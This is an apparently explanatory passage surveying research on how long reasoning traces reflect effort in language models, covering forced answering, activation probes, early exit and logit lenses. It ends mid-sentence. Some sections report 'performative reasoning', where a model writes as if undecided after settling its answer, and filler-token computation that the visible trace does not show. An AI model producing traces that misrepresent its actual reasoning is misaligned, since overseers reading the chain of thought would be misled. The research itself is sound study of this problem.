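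Arthur chose a task in which a problem's form doesn't show how hard it is, unlike syllogisms, which look harder with "some" and "not" than with only "all". In one of his 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with people having to make something seem like part of the act. The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance.

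Arthur timed 120 people, with about 30 answering each item. Much of the variation in their times came from reading, since item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. He therefore used partial correlations, which remove the part of each measure that length predicts. Across seven reasoning models at temperature zero, the partial correlation between token counts and human times ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts explained about 30% of the remaining variation in human times. Averaging over repeated runs raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55.

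Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, by telling it to think step by step. Its partial correlation was 0.20, weak but statistically significant. The partial correlation for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from the same family, was 0.33, but with 160 items the difference could easily be due to chance. Part of the link between length and difficulty may therefore come from ordinary text generation, since explaining a confusing story takes more words than explaining a clear one, even for a model that hasn't been trained to reason.

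Together, the human studies suggest that questions with longer typical traces are more likely to be ones that people also answer slowly, provided the questions are of the same kind, the model is the same, and prompt length is taken into account. The correlations are mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, so there will be many exceptions.

### Mazes from outside the training data

Human response times are an indirect measure of how much work a problem takes. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used an exact count instead. They defined the difficulty of a maze on a 30-by-30 grid as the number of operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs to solve it. At each step, A* explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance traveled so far and an estimate of the distance left.

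They then trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For each maze, the training text contained a complete log of the A* operations followed by the shortest path. The log served as the reasoning trace, so a model that had learned the algorithm would write a trace exactly as long as the true log.

Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes. On 1,000 new mazes made the same way, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces were visibly longer when A* needed more operations. This relation disappeared on mazes from a generator that places walls differently. The model did worst on grids with no walls, producing a valid path for only 5 of 100. On some of the easiest of these grids, it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

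Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem inherently requires. Their results support this for the maze model they studied, although the main text shows the relation only in scatter plots, without correlations. It is less certain how far the conclusion extends to commercial reasoning models, because the maze model is small and learned only by imitating logs, while reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Some of the maze model's longest traces may also be failures in which it lost its place in the log and couldn't detect where to stop.

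Even so, the experiment separates two meanings of "hard" that the human studies mix together. An empty grid is easy for any search algorithm but hard for a model trained only on mazes full of walls. A long trace may mean that a question takes many steps, or that the model was trained on few like it. An operator might accept a long trace in the first case, but in the second might only need to rewrite a simple question that was in an unusual format.

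### Traces that get shorter as puzzles get harder

The relation can also reverse. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size can be increased step by step. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

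In all five configurations tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of reasoning tokens rose with the size of the puzzle until accuracy approached zero, then fell as the puzzles grew further. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most cases the traces were far below the length limit, which was 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek-R1, so the models had not simply run out of space.

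Critics mostly disputed the broader conclusion that reasoning models hit a fundamental barrier. Conffab's *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2026), for instance, argues that Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of reasoning. The objection is reasonable, since writing out a long list of moves is more repetitive than insightful, but it doesn't change the token counts.

Traces may get shorter on the largest puzzles partly because the required answer becomes extremely long. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for 13 disks takes over 80,000 tokens, which is more than the limit allows. A model trained to give usable answers might reasonably describe the method instead of listing 8,191 moves, and its trace would be short for that reason. Answer length can't explain the first failures, because the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the solution has only 255 moves.

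The puzzles also give some support to the explanation from the maze study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training. They therefore compare different sizes of the same puzzle and avoid ranking the puzzles against each other.

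These models date from early 2025, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show where current models fail. The shape of the curve matters more for interpreting a token count. If tokens rise and then fall with difficulty, a trace of 8,000 tokens could come from a puzzle the model can solve or from one far beyond it, and a short trace is not good evidence that a question was easy. Repeated runs may help distinguish these cases. When a model stops early on a problem it can't solve, its answers are likely to vary between runs, while its answers to an easy question should usually be the same.

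### Longer traces for an easier choice

The longer traces described so far came from problems that were difficult in some sense, at least for the model. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, found a large increase in computation that had a different cause. They had models play a game with several baskets of prizes. The value of each prize is hidden at first, and the player can give up 2 points to reveal one. The player then chooses a basket and receives its value, minus the points spent on reveals.

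In some rounds, the game began by offering one basket as a default, which the player could accept or decline. Such a default is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without restricting it. At the same effort setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run with the default as without it.

The default did not make the game harder. A simple rule chose a basket with many prizes as the default, so accepting it was usually a good move. People's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points when they had a default, and nearly all the models ended up between 175 and 179. An operator who judged difficulty only by the bill would wrongly conclude that the rounds with a default were harder.

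Cherep and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed more reasoning to evaluate the offer. But the threefold figure is an estimate of monetary cost, which depends on the number of steps in a round as well as the length of each trace. Finding out how much of the increase came from longer reasoning would require token counts for each step.

The method a model uses can also greatly affect the length of its trace. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a checkerboard problem that a person can solve with a short argument, but DeepSeek-R1 used more than 7,000 tokens on it. A trace like this is long because the model missed a shortcut, and a small hint in the prompt might remove most of it.

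### Finding the cause by editing the question

Many things can lengthen a trace, so an operator who wants to know why a particular trace is long has to experiment, changing only one feature of the question and seeing whether the typical length changes. Hu and Wang's arithmetic comparisons are close to this, and the edits to a single question can be even smaller. For example, replacing 27 + 45 with 23 + 45 removes a carry and changes almost nothing else.

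| Suspected cause | Edit |
|---|---|
| The number of steps | Simplify one step and keep the wording |
| An unfamiliar format | Restate the same problem in standard terms |
| A suggested answer or default | Delete the suggestion |
| Irrelevant material | Remove it, or replace it with neutral text of the same length |
| A missed shortcut | Add a one-sentence hint |

Every edit to the question also changes its wording, which alone might affect the length of the trace. The operator should therefore include at least one control version that rephrases the question without changing its content. Two or three are better because they show how much the length varies when the content stays the same.

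The operator then runs every version k times with the same model version and effort setting, preferably in mixed order in case the provider changes something during the test. As before, the comparison uses the mean logarithm ȳ of the reasoning counts and their standard deviation s:

$$d = \bar{y}_{\text{edited}} - \bar{y}_{\text{original}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{edited}}^2 + s_{\text{original}}^2}{k}}.$$

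The ratio of typical lengths is e raised to the power d. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of ρ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$k \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{(\ln \rho)^2}$$

runs. With s = 0.3, this comes to about 9 runs for a ratio of 1.5 and 43 for a ratio of 1.2. For a threefold difference the formula gives only 2, though a handful more are necessary to estimate s at all. Large effects are cheap to find, and small ones are rarely worth the expense.

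#### The contract question again

The reasoning traces for the invented contract question from the previous section had a typical length of 2,820 tokens, 28% above the prediction. Suppose the contract contains two inconsistent dates and the prompt mentions a colleague's opinion about the answer. The operator tests both features, adds one control, and runs each version 20 new times, including the original. The standard deviation is 0.3 for each version, and the original's typical length is again 2,820 tokens.

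| Version | Typical tokens | Ratio to the original | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's opinion deleted | 1,900 | 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
| Dates made consistent | 2,650 | 0.94 | 0.78 to 1.13 |
| Rephrased, same content | 2,980 | 1.06 | 0.88 to 1.27 |

Deleting the opinion shortens the typical trace by a third, far more than rephrasing changes it. The trace is then shorter than the 2,200 tokens predicted from the question's type and length, so the opinion is enough to account for the whole excess. The inconsistent dates have no clear effect on trace length, although a lawyer might have picked them as the hard part.

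Because the operator made the change, this is evidence of a cause and not just a correlation. It applies only to the typical trace for this question, model and effort setting. No edit can explain the part of the logged 4,800 tokens that was due to chance.

The result also doesn't show what the model did with the opinion. The model may have checked the colleague's reasoning against the contract, or repeated the opinion several times while drafting a polite disagreement. Further edits to the prompt can narrow this down. If the opinion adds many tokens only when it disagrees with the model's usual answer, the disagreement is the more likely cause. Testing whether the extra tokens influenced the answer requires changing the trace instead of the prompt.

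An edit can shorten the trace without making the question easier, as the game with the default basket shows. When the correct answer is known, the operator can compare accuracy as well as length. If simplifying a step shortens the trace and makes the answers more often correct, the step was probably hard for the model. If the trace gets shorter and accuracy stays the same, the edited feature may only have given the model more to write about.

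Finding no effect is harder to interpret, because two features may each be enough to trigger a long trace. Deleting either one then changes nothing, and only deleting both reveals their role. An operator who suspects this can test edits in pairs, but this quickly increases the number of versions and the risk of a false alarm. If five edits have no effect, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is about 23%. It is safer to choose a few likely causes before seeing any results, and to repeat a surprising result with fresh runs before relying on it.

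## How much of a reasoning trace affects the answer

Experiments on the trace usually try to find the commitment point, the place after which the model's final answer no longer changes. Researchers look for it by cutting the trace short, reading the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for each token), or showing the text so far to a second model.

### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

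The most direct method is forced answering. The experimenter cuts the trace partway, appends the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and lets the model complete the sentence. Repeating this at many points shows what the model would have answered if its reasoning had stopped at each one. For a multiple-choice question, the model needs to generate only one token, and the probabilities of the letters A to D also give its confidence.

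Papers differ on which answer marks the commitment point. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use the first cut at which the forced answer is correct. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, also requires the answer to stay correct at every later cut. He tested three training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B on adding four-digit and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the sum straight from the prompt, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps of written reasoning and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, fewer than 19% of the traces in any comparison had reached an answer that stayed correct. Under Parekh and Goyal's definition, many of the same traces would count as committed before the first word of reasoning.

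Dalton suggests that a cut in the middle of a column sum pushes the model toward stating a partial result, even if it could still work out the full one. A forced answer therefore depends partly on where the cut falls. For measuring effort, the stricter definition is the safer one, with one change: the forced answers should match the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If Aᵢ is the forced answer after sentence i of a trace with n sentences, the commitment point is

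$$i^* = \min\{\,i : A_j = A_n \text{ for every } j \ge i\,\}.$$

### Predicting the answer from activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose, given only the beginning of its trace.

Boppana and colleagues first tried a linear probe, which reads the activations of one token and computes a weighted sum for each option. For DeepSeek-R1, it was right 32% of the time, compared with about 28% for guessing. They explain that not every token in a long trace is likely to hold the final answer. A model may settle on option B at the end of one sentence and spend the next hundred tokens on something else. Attention lets the model retrieve the answer later without copying it forward at each step.

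An attention probe looks for the answer across all the tokens so far. A simple version works like this:

1. Collect the activations h₁ to h_t that one layer computed for the tokens up to the cut.
2. Multiply each of them with a learned vector q, which gives every token a relevance score.
3. Turn the scores into weights that sum to one.
4. Multiply the activations by a learned matrix V, which gives a score per option, and add these up using the weights.
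5. Convert the totals into a probability for each option.

$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k \le t} e^{\,q \cdot h_k}}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{j \le t} a_j V h_j\Big)$$

Boppana and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, using randomly chosen beginnings of traces so that the probes would work at any length. The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions.

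Such a probe might solve the questions itself instead of reading the model's answer. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. That rules out little, since no probe could predict random labels for questions it has never seen. A different result is better evidence that the probe reads the model's answer. A probe trained on general exam questions picked DeepSeek-R1's final answer 68% of the time on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, with no further training.

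Even an accurate probe measures something slightly different from forced answering. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes the answer a model would give if it stopped now from the answer it will end with if it continues. A probe may predict the final answer long before the model could state it. The model may also not use the information the probe reads. Dalton could read the carries in an addition from the activations, but when he changed the activations along the directions his probe had found, the answers didn't change accordingly.

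### Asking a second model

For the third method, Boppana and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text so far and asked which option the first model was going to choose. They told Gemini not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference. This method detects a choice only when the text reveals it. If the probe and the forced answers match the final answer well before Gemini's predictions do, the first model is writing as if it were undecided. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

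They found a lot of it on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, many of which mainly require recall. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the start, but the model still went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last.

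Boppana and colleagues compared sets of questions by measuring how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. Their gap measure is the average absolute difference between the slopes.

| Model and questions | Probe against second model | Forced answers against second model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
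| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value of 0.417 means that the probe found the answer much earlier than the second model, which then caught up. It does not mean that 42% of the trace was superfluous. Because the measure compares slopes, a constant lead counts as zero. On GPQA Diamond, the probe and the forced answers were still somewhat ahead of the second model, so the 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 means only that all the methods improved at about the same pace.

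The gap also depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B had a sizable gap even on the science questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux started near chance and rose steeply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may need most of its trace to answer a question that a large model can answer almost from memory.

### Where the answer settles

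Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence. They used three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) and four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science. They kept only traces that made a difference, dropping those where the model was right without any reasoning or where the trace raised its confidence by less than 0.5. With pᵢ as the probability of the most likely first token of the forced answer after sentence i, they placed the commitment point at the largest single rise:

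$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. So in most traces, a single sentence takes the model from no clear answer to its final one.

The position of the commitment point varied more between models than between sets of problems. Gemma often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. At these rates, a 5,000-token trace from Gemma has 650 to 1,150 tokens before the commitment point, while one from GPT-OSS-20B has 2,150 to 3,400. This is another reason not to compare raw token counts across models. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that need no reasoning, and including them would have made the average position earlier.

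Some of the length before the commitment point comes from answers that the model tried and dropped. GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500 averaged 688 tokens when the model assigned high confidence to a different answer before its final one, and 306 tokens when it did not.

Scalena and colleagues also tested the parts of the trace before and after the commitment point by corrupting each one. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME competition problems, they changed randomly chosen numbers by up to five and forced the model to answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the commitment point, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the rates were 27% and 72%.

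The conclusion that the later text has little to no effect on the answer is somewhat stronger than the data allow. The test that corrupted the early part also removed everything after it, so the model had no later sentences that might have corrected the error. Corrupting half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model evidently still uses the later text, even if it could have answered without it.

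### What "wait" and "aha" indicate

Many traces contain moments where the model appears to change course. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark three kinds: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, traces in which the probe was confident throughout had 0.020 such moments per step, and the other traces had 0.045. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

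Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that the moments reflect real uncertainty. The rates differ by a factor of about two, and DeepSeek-R1's most confident traces still had one such moment every 50 steps. This is weaker evidence than their abstract suggests, where they write that the moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Tests for a link between individual moments and shifts in the probe's prediction gave mixed results that varied with the model, the questions and the size of the time window.

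Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that open with words like "wait" or "but" and found them about equally common before and after the commitment point. A single "wait" is therefore very weak evidence that the answer was still undecided when the model wrote it, though a trace full of such words is some evidence that the question was difficult for the model.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced the probability of eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", while the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generated its responses. Responses to MATH-500 problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little change in accuracy at any level of difficulty. One reason may be that using these words makes the model more likely to use them again. When they inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, another "wait"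 became about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions.

The result shows that, in this small model, a habit of phrasing that the answers hardly needed was associated with about 1,000 tokens per response. Checking may still be useful, because the model could still check its work using different words.

### Stopping at the commitment point

If the answer settles early, a system can save tokens by cutting the trace short and asking for the answer, which is called a reasoning exit. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes several rules for when to do this. One forces an answer at regular intervals and stops once several in a row agree. Another stops when the model's confidence in a trial answer, measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is high enough. Others use a probe or a second model.

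Boppana and colleagues report that using their attention probe to decide when to stop reasoning saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond at similar accuracy. They also report that, with DeepSeek-R1 at particular confidence thresholds, stopping early saved 68% and 50% of tokens, respectively, and kept 97% of the original accuracy on both sets. The savings depend on how much accuracy one is willing to give up.

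An operator would also want a probe to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Scalena and colleagues trained their probes only on MATH-500, to classify each sentence as coming before any confident guess, during a temporary guess or after the final one. On competition mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, the probes for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B detected the commitment point within two sentences in 69% to 98% of traces, but signaled it too early in up to 21%. On the logic puzzles, using GPT-OSS-20B's probe to decide when to stop reasoning reduced accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens.

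Zhou and colleagues are more skeptical about the benefits of a reasoning exit. They tested 44 settings of various stopping rules on MATH-500, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues used, and none both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens. Even a rule given the correct answers, which could always stop at the best moment, improved accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, though it saved 39% of the tokens. The improvement was small because further reasoning rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers had the model continue four times from each of 379 points where it already had the correct answer, and from 348 of those points it kept that answer every time.

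The decision is even harder before the model has started reasoning. Tan and colleagues used the same kinds of rules to decide whether a 7-billion-parameter model should reason at all, and the rule based on agreement between answers lowered the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 47.5% to 31.3%.

### Dots that improve the answer

Unlike the text discussed so far, which makes the model's work look greater than it was, filler tokens make it look smaller. These tokens, such as a row of dots, have no content but can still improve the answer. The model runs a full forward pass on each dot, and later tokens can use the keys and values it stores there.

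Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, demonstrated this with a 34-million-parameter transformer trained to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The model learned to do this perfectly with dots between the list and the answer, but failed without them. In the solution Pfau and colleagues had in mind, each dot handles one pair of items, a later layer looks for a third item that completes the triple, and the answer token checks all the dots for a match.

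The model processes all the dots at the same time, so they add parallel computation but don't lengthen the chain of sequential steps as written steps do. Models also needed special training to use the dots, on worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, had gained nothing from filler.

Some newer models benefit from filler without such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed filler between the question and the answer and allowed no written reasoning. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 could write the filler dots itself with its normal reasoning turned off. In the attempts where it did, 25 dots raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%.

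Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the computation at the dots. They used pairs of questions that each add the same number to a different fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, and copied the keys and values stored at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. The researchers also recovered the intermediate values from the activations at the dots in 82% to 94% of cases.

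Filler can improve accuracy without adding work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained when they prevented the filler from attending to any earlier text, including the question. The filler must have helped in some other way in that test, perhaps by changing how the answer token distributed its attention. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions from tokens such as spaces and periods, but large numbers of padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in most of the models.

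Judging effort by reading a trace is therefore risky. A careful-looking second check may have no effect on the answer, and a passage that only repeats the question may give the model room for computation that does affect it. Forced answering, which cuts the trace short and makes the model answer, avoids this problem because the cut removes the forward passes along with the words. To separate the effect of the words from that of the computation at their positions, an experimenter can replace a passage with as many dots as it had tokens. If the answer changes when the passage is deleted but not when dots replace it, the answer depended more on the positions than on the words.

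### Reading progress from activations

A model's activations also contain some information about how far it is through a reasoning trace. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes linear probes that estimate its progress from the activations of a single token. The estimates correlate with the true position, but less well on longer traces.

Dividing the number of tokens so far by the estimated progress gives an implied total length. Early in a trace, a small error in the progress estimate changes this length a lot. At token 1,000, an estimate of 10% implies 10,000 tokens, while 15% implies about 6,700. The correlation also doesn't show that the model plans its length in advance, since a probe could detect signs that a trace is starting or wrapping up. Progress is also different from commitment, because a trace can be 30% complete and already past its commitment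 point, as Gemma's often were.

### A corrected token count

One way to correct the count of reasoning tokens is to include only those up to the commitment point, the end of sentence i*. The corrected count is zero if the model gives the same answer with no trace and at every cut after that. This is probably common on easy questions, judging by Vankov and colleagues' test without traces.

In the invented contract example, the model's logged answer used 4,800 reasoning tokens. The question is which clause sets the notice period, and the colleague mentioned in the prompt had suggested clause 4. The operator forces the model to give an answer after every 600 reasoning tokens.

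| Tokens kept | Forced answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clause 4 | 0.45 |
| 600 | Clause 4 | 0.48 |
| 1,200 | Clause 9 | 0.50 |
| 1,800 | Clause 4 | 0.46 |
| 2,400 | Clause 9 | 0.91 |
| 3,000 | Clause 9 | 0.93 |
| 3,600 | Clause 9 | 0.89 |
| 4,200 | Clause 9 | 0.95 |
| 4,800 | Clause 9 | 0.97 |

The answer is stable from 2,400 tokens on. The operator then cuts the trace after every sentence between tokens 1,800 and 2,400 and finds that the answer last changes at token 2,150. The corrected count is therefore 2,150 tokens, or 45% of the trace. Using the first match, at 1,200 tokens, would have given 25% and left out the model's later return to clause 4.

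The coarse cuts take little extra computation if the server still has the keys and values for the trace. Zhou and colleagues allow 48 tokens for each forced answer, so nine cuts take 432 tokens, or 9% of the original trace. If each sentence had 20 tokens, cutting after every sentence would take 240 cuts and 11,520 tokens. However, coarse cuts can miss a brief change of answer late in the trace, in which case the corrected count is too low.

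It is best to record both the corrected count and the full one, because a shorter trace can still consist mostly of text written after the model has committed to an answer. Parekh and Goyal trained a model on programming problems with a penalty for length. Its traces were 8% shorter than those of a model trained without the penalty, but the share of traces that their probe flagged as mostly post-commitment text rose from 27% to 37%.

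### Why the later tokens may still do something

The corrected count treats every token after the commitment point as unnecessary, which was true for the answer in that trace, but the commitment point can only be identified afterward. At token 2,150 in the example, it was not certain that the model would stay with clause 9. The remaining 2,650 tokens may have included a real check that found no mistake. A check that confirms the answer doesn't change the forced answers, so they can't show whether one took place.

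Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence that later reasoning can correct errors. At 90 points where the model already had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and that a different answer was correct. When they forced the model to answer right after the insertion, it was correct only 32% of the time. When it continued reasoning instead, its final answer was correct 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the insertion. The later tokens improved accuracy greatly when the trace contained an error, but little otherwise.

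Scalena and colleagues add that text after the commitment point may help the model judge its own confidence or answer follow-up questions, which forced answering doesn't measure. The method also needs a question with a single short answer. For a legal memo or a long piece of code, the model may settle on the overall conclusion early but still change important details in later reasoning.

An operator who can continue a stored trace can test whether the later reasoning in that trace checks the answer. In the contract example, the operator would insert, just after token 2,150, a false claim that clause 4 is the correct answer, and let the model continue ten or twenty times. If the model usually returns to clause 9, but does not when forced to answer directly after the claim, the reasoning after that point can catch such an error, and the corrected count leaves out work that could have affected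 the answer.

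## How many layers do useful work

A model runs every layer on every token, but a layer does not always change much. Effective depth is an estimate of how many of a model's layers contribute new computation to the output. Researchers estimate it with several tests, which can give very different numbers for the same model, so a figure for effective depth means little without the name of the test.

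### Why a layer can run and change little

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If hₗ is the residual stream before layer l and fₗ is the layer's output, then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l, \qquad f_l = \text{Layer}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)).$$

Norm rescales the input to a standard length. Most current models use this design, called pre-layer normalization. Because the inputs have about the same length, the outputs tend to have similar lengths too, while the residual stream keeps growing.

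*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how the residual stream grows if each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. The squared lengths add up, so after L layers the residual stream has a length of about √L. After 64 layers its length is about 8, and one more vector of length 1 turns it by only about 7 degrees. To overwrite what is already there, the next layer would need an output about eight times as long.

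Training could make later layers' outputs longer by increasing their weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most developers use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Consistent with this, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that the variance of the residual stream accumulates with depth, while the variance of what each layer adds grows only moderately. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nearly half of the layers in modern models are less effective than expected and attributes this to pre-layer normalization.

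*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia-410m, a small open model. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all turned it by similar small angles. In deeper models of the same family, the angles shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Liu and colleagues argue that most layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging, much as the mean of many noisy measurements is more accurate than any single one. If so, removing one layer changes the prediction little, but removing many makes it clearly worse. The amount of computation that counts as useful then depends on how many layers the experimenter removes at once. Similarly, if a model works out a sum twice in its trace, the amount that counts as useful depends on whether the experimenter removes one copy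 or both.

### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

The logit lens is a way to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies the model's own output matrix W to the residual stream at that layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W\,\text{Norm}(h_l)).$$

The logit lens reads a prediction from an intermediate layer as if the remaining layers added nothing. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions often came close to the final one long before the last layer. But in one example, where GPT-2 only had to repeat the word "plasma" from the previous sentence, the word became the top prediction only in the last layers. Until then, the model must have stored the word in a form that the lens didn't detect.

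Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found worse problems with the logit lens in other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they compared the lens's predictions, averaged over many tokens, with the average of the model's final predictions. The two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens systematically favored some words over others. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token at more than half the layers. One cause is that models represent the same information differently at different layers, while the output matrix fits only the last layer.

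Their solution, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ, to bring the prediction at layer l as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted the final output better. A lens trained on LLaMA also worked well on Vicuna, a finetuned version of LLaMA, so an operator may not need a new lens after every round of finetuning.

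The plain logit lens is better than the tuned lens for some purposes. The tuned lens's matrix can do some of the work of the layers it skips, so it may find an answer at a layer where the model still has to convert it into readable form. Curth and colleagues wanted to know how close each layer was to a state from which the model could output the answer directly, so they chose the plain logit lens.

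### Observing a layer and interfering with it

Neither lens shows whether the model needs a layer. If the right word is on top at layer 40, the later layers may still be doing something necessary. The same limitation applies to the simplest test of effective depth, the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream:

$$\cos(f_l, h_l) = \frac{f_l \cdot h_l}{\|f_l\|\,\|h_l\|}.$$

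A cosine similarity near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value that it erases something, and a positive value that it strengthens what is already there. Csordás and colleagues warn that when a layer erases one thing and writes another, only the erasing may show up. Cosine similarity and the two lenses are correlational because they only record what happens in a normal forward pass.

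Other tests intervene in the forward pass and measure the consequences. To test a layer s by skipping it, an experimenter runs a prompt once normally and once with the residual stream passed unchanged from layer s to the next one. The effect on a later layer l is the relative change in its output,

$$e_{s,l} = \frac{\|f_l - \tilde{f}_l\|}{\|f_l\|},$$

where the tilde marks the run without layer s. To find out whether later tokens depend on the layer, the experimenter skips it only up to some position in the text and measures only after that position. Csordás and colleagues summarize these effects in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect eₗ on later tokens:

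$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

In an 80-layer model, the score is 40.5 if all layers matter equally and 20.5 if only the first 40 matter, each equally.

Residual erasure targets a token instead of a layer. The experimenter replaces one token's residual stream at a certain layer with an average over many texts. If the answer changes, later layers were still using that token's information. Repeating this at every layer shows how deep into the model the information remains necessary.

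Causal patching uses two versions of a prompt that lead to different answers, for example a family story with "brother" in one version and "father" in the other. The experimenter runs the altered version but copies in the residual stream of the original at one token and one layer. If D is the score of the original answer minus the score of the altered one, the share of the original prediction that this restores is

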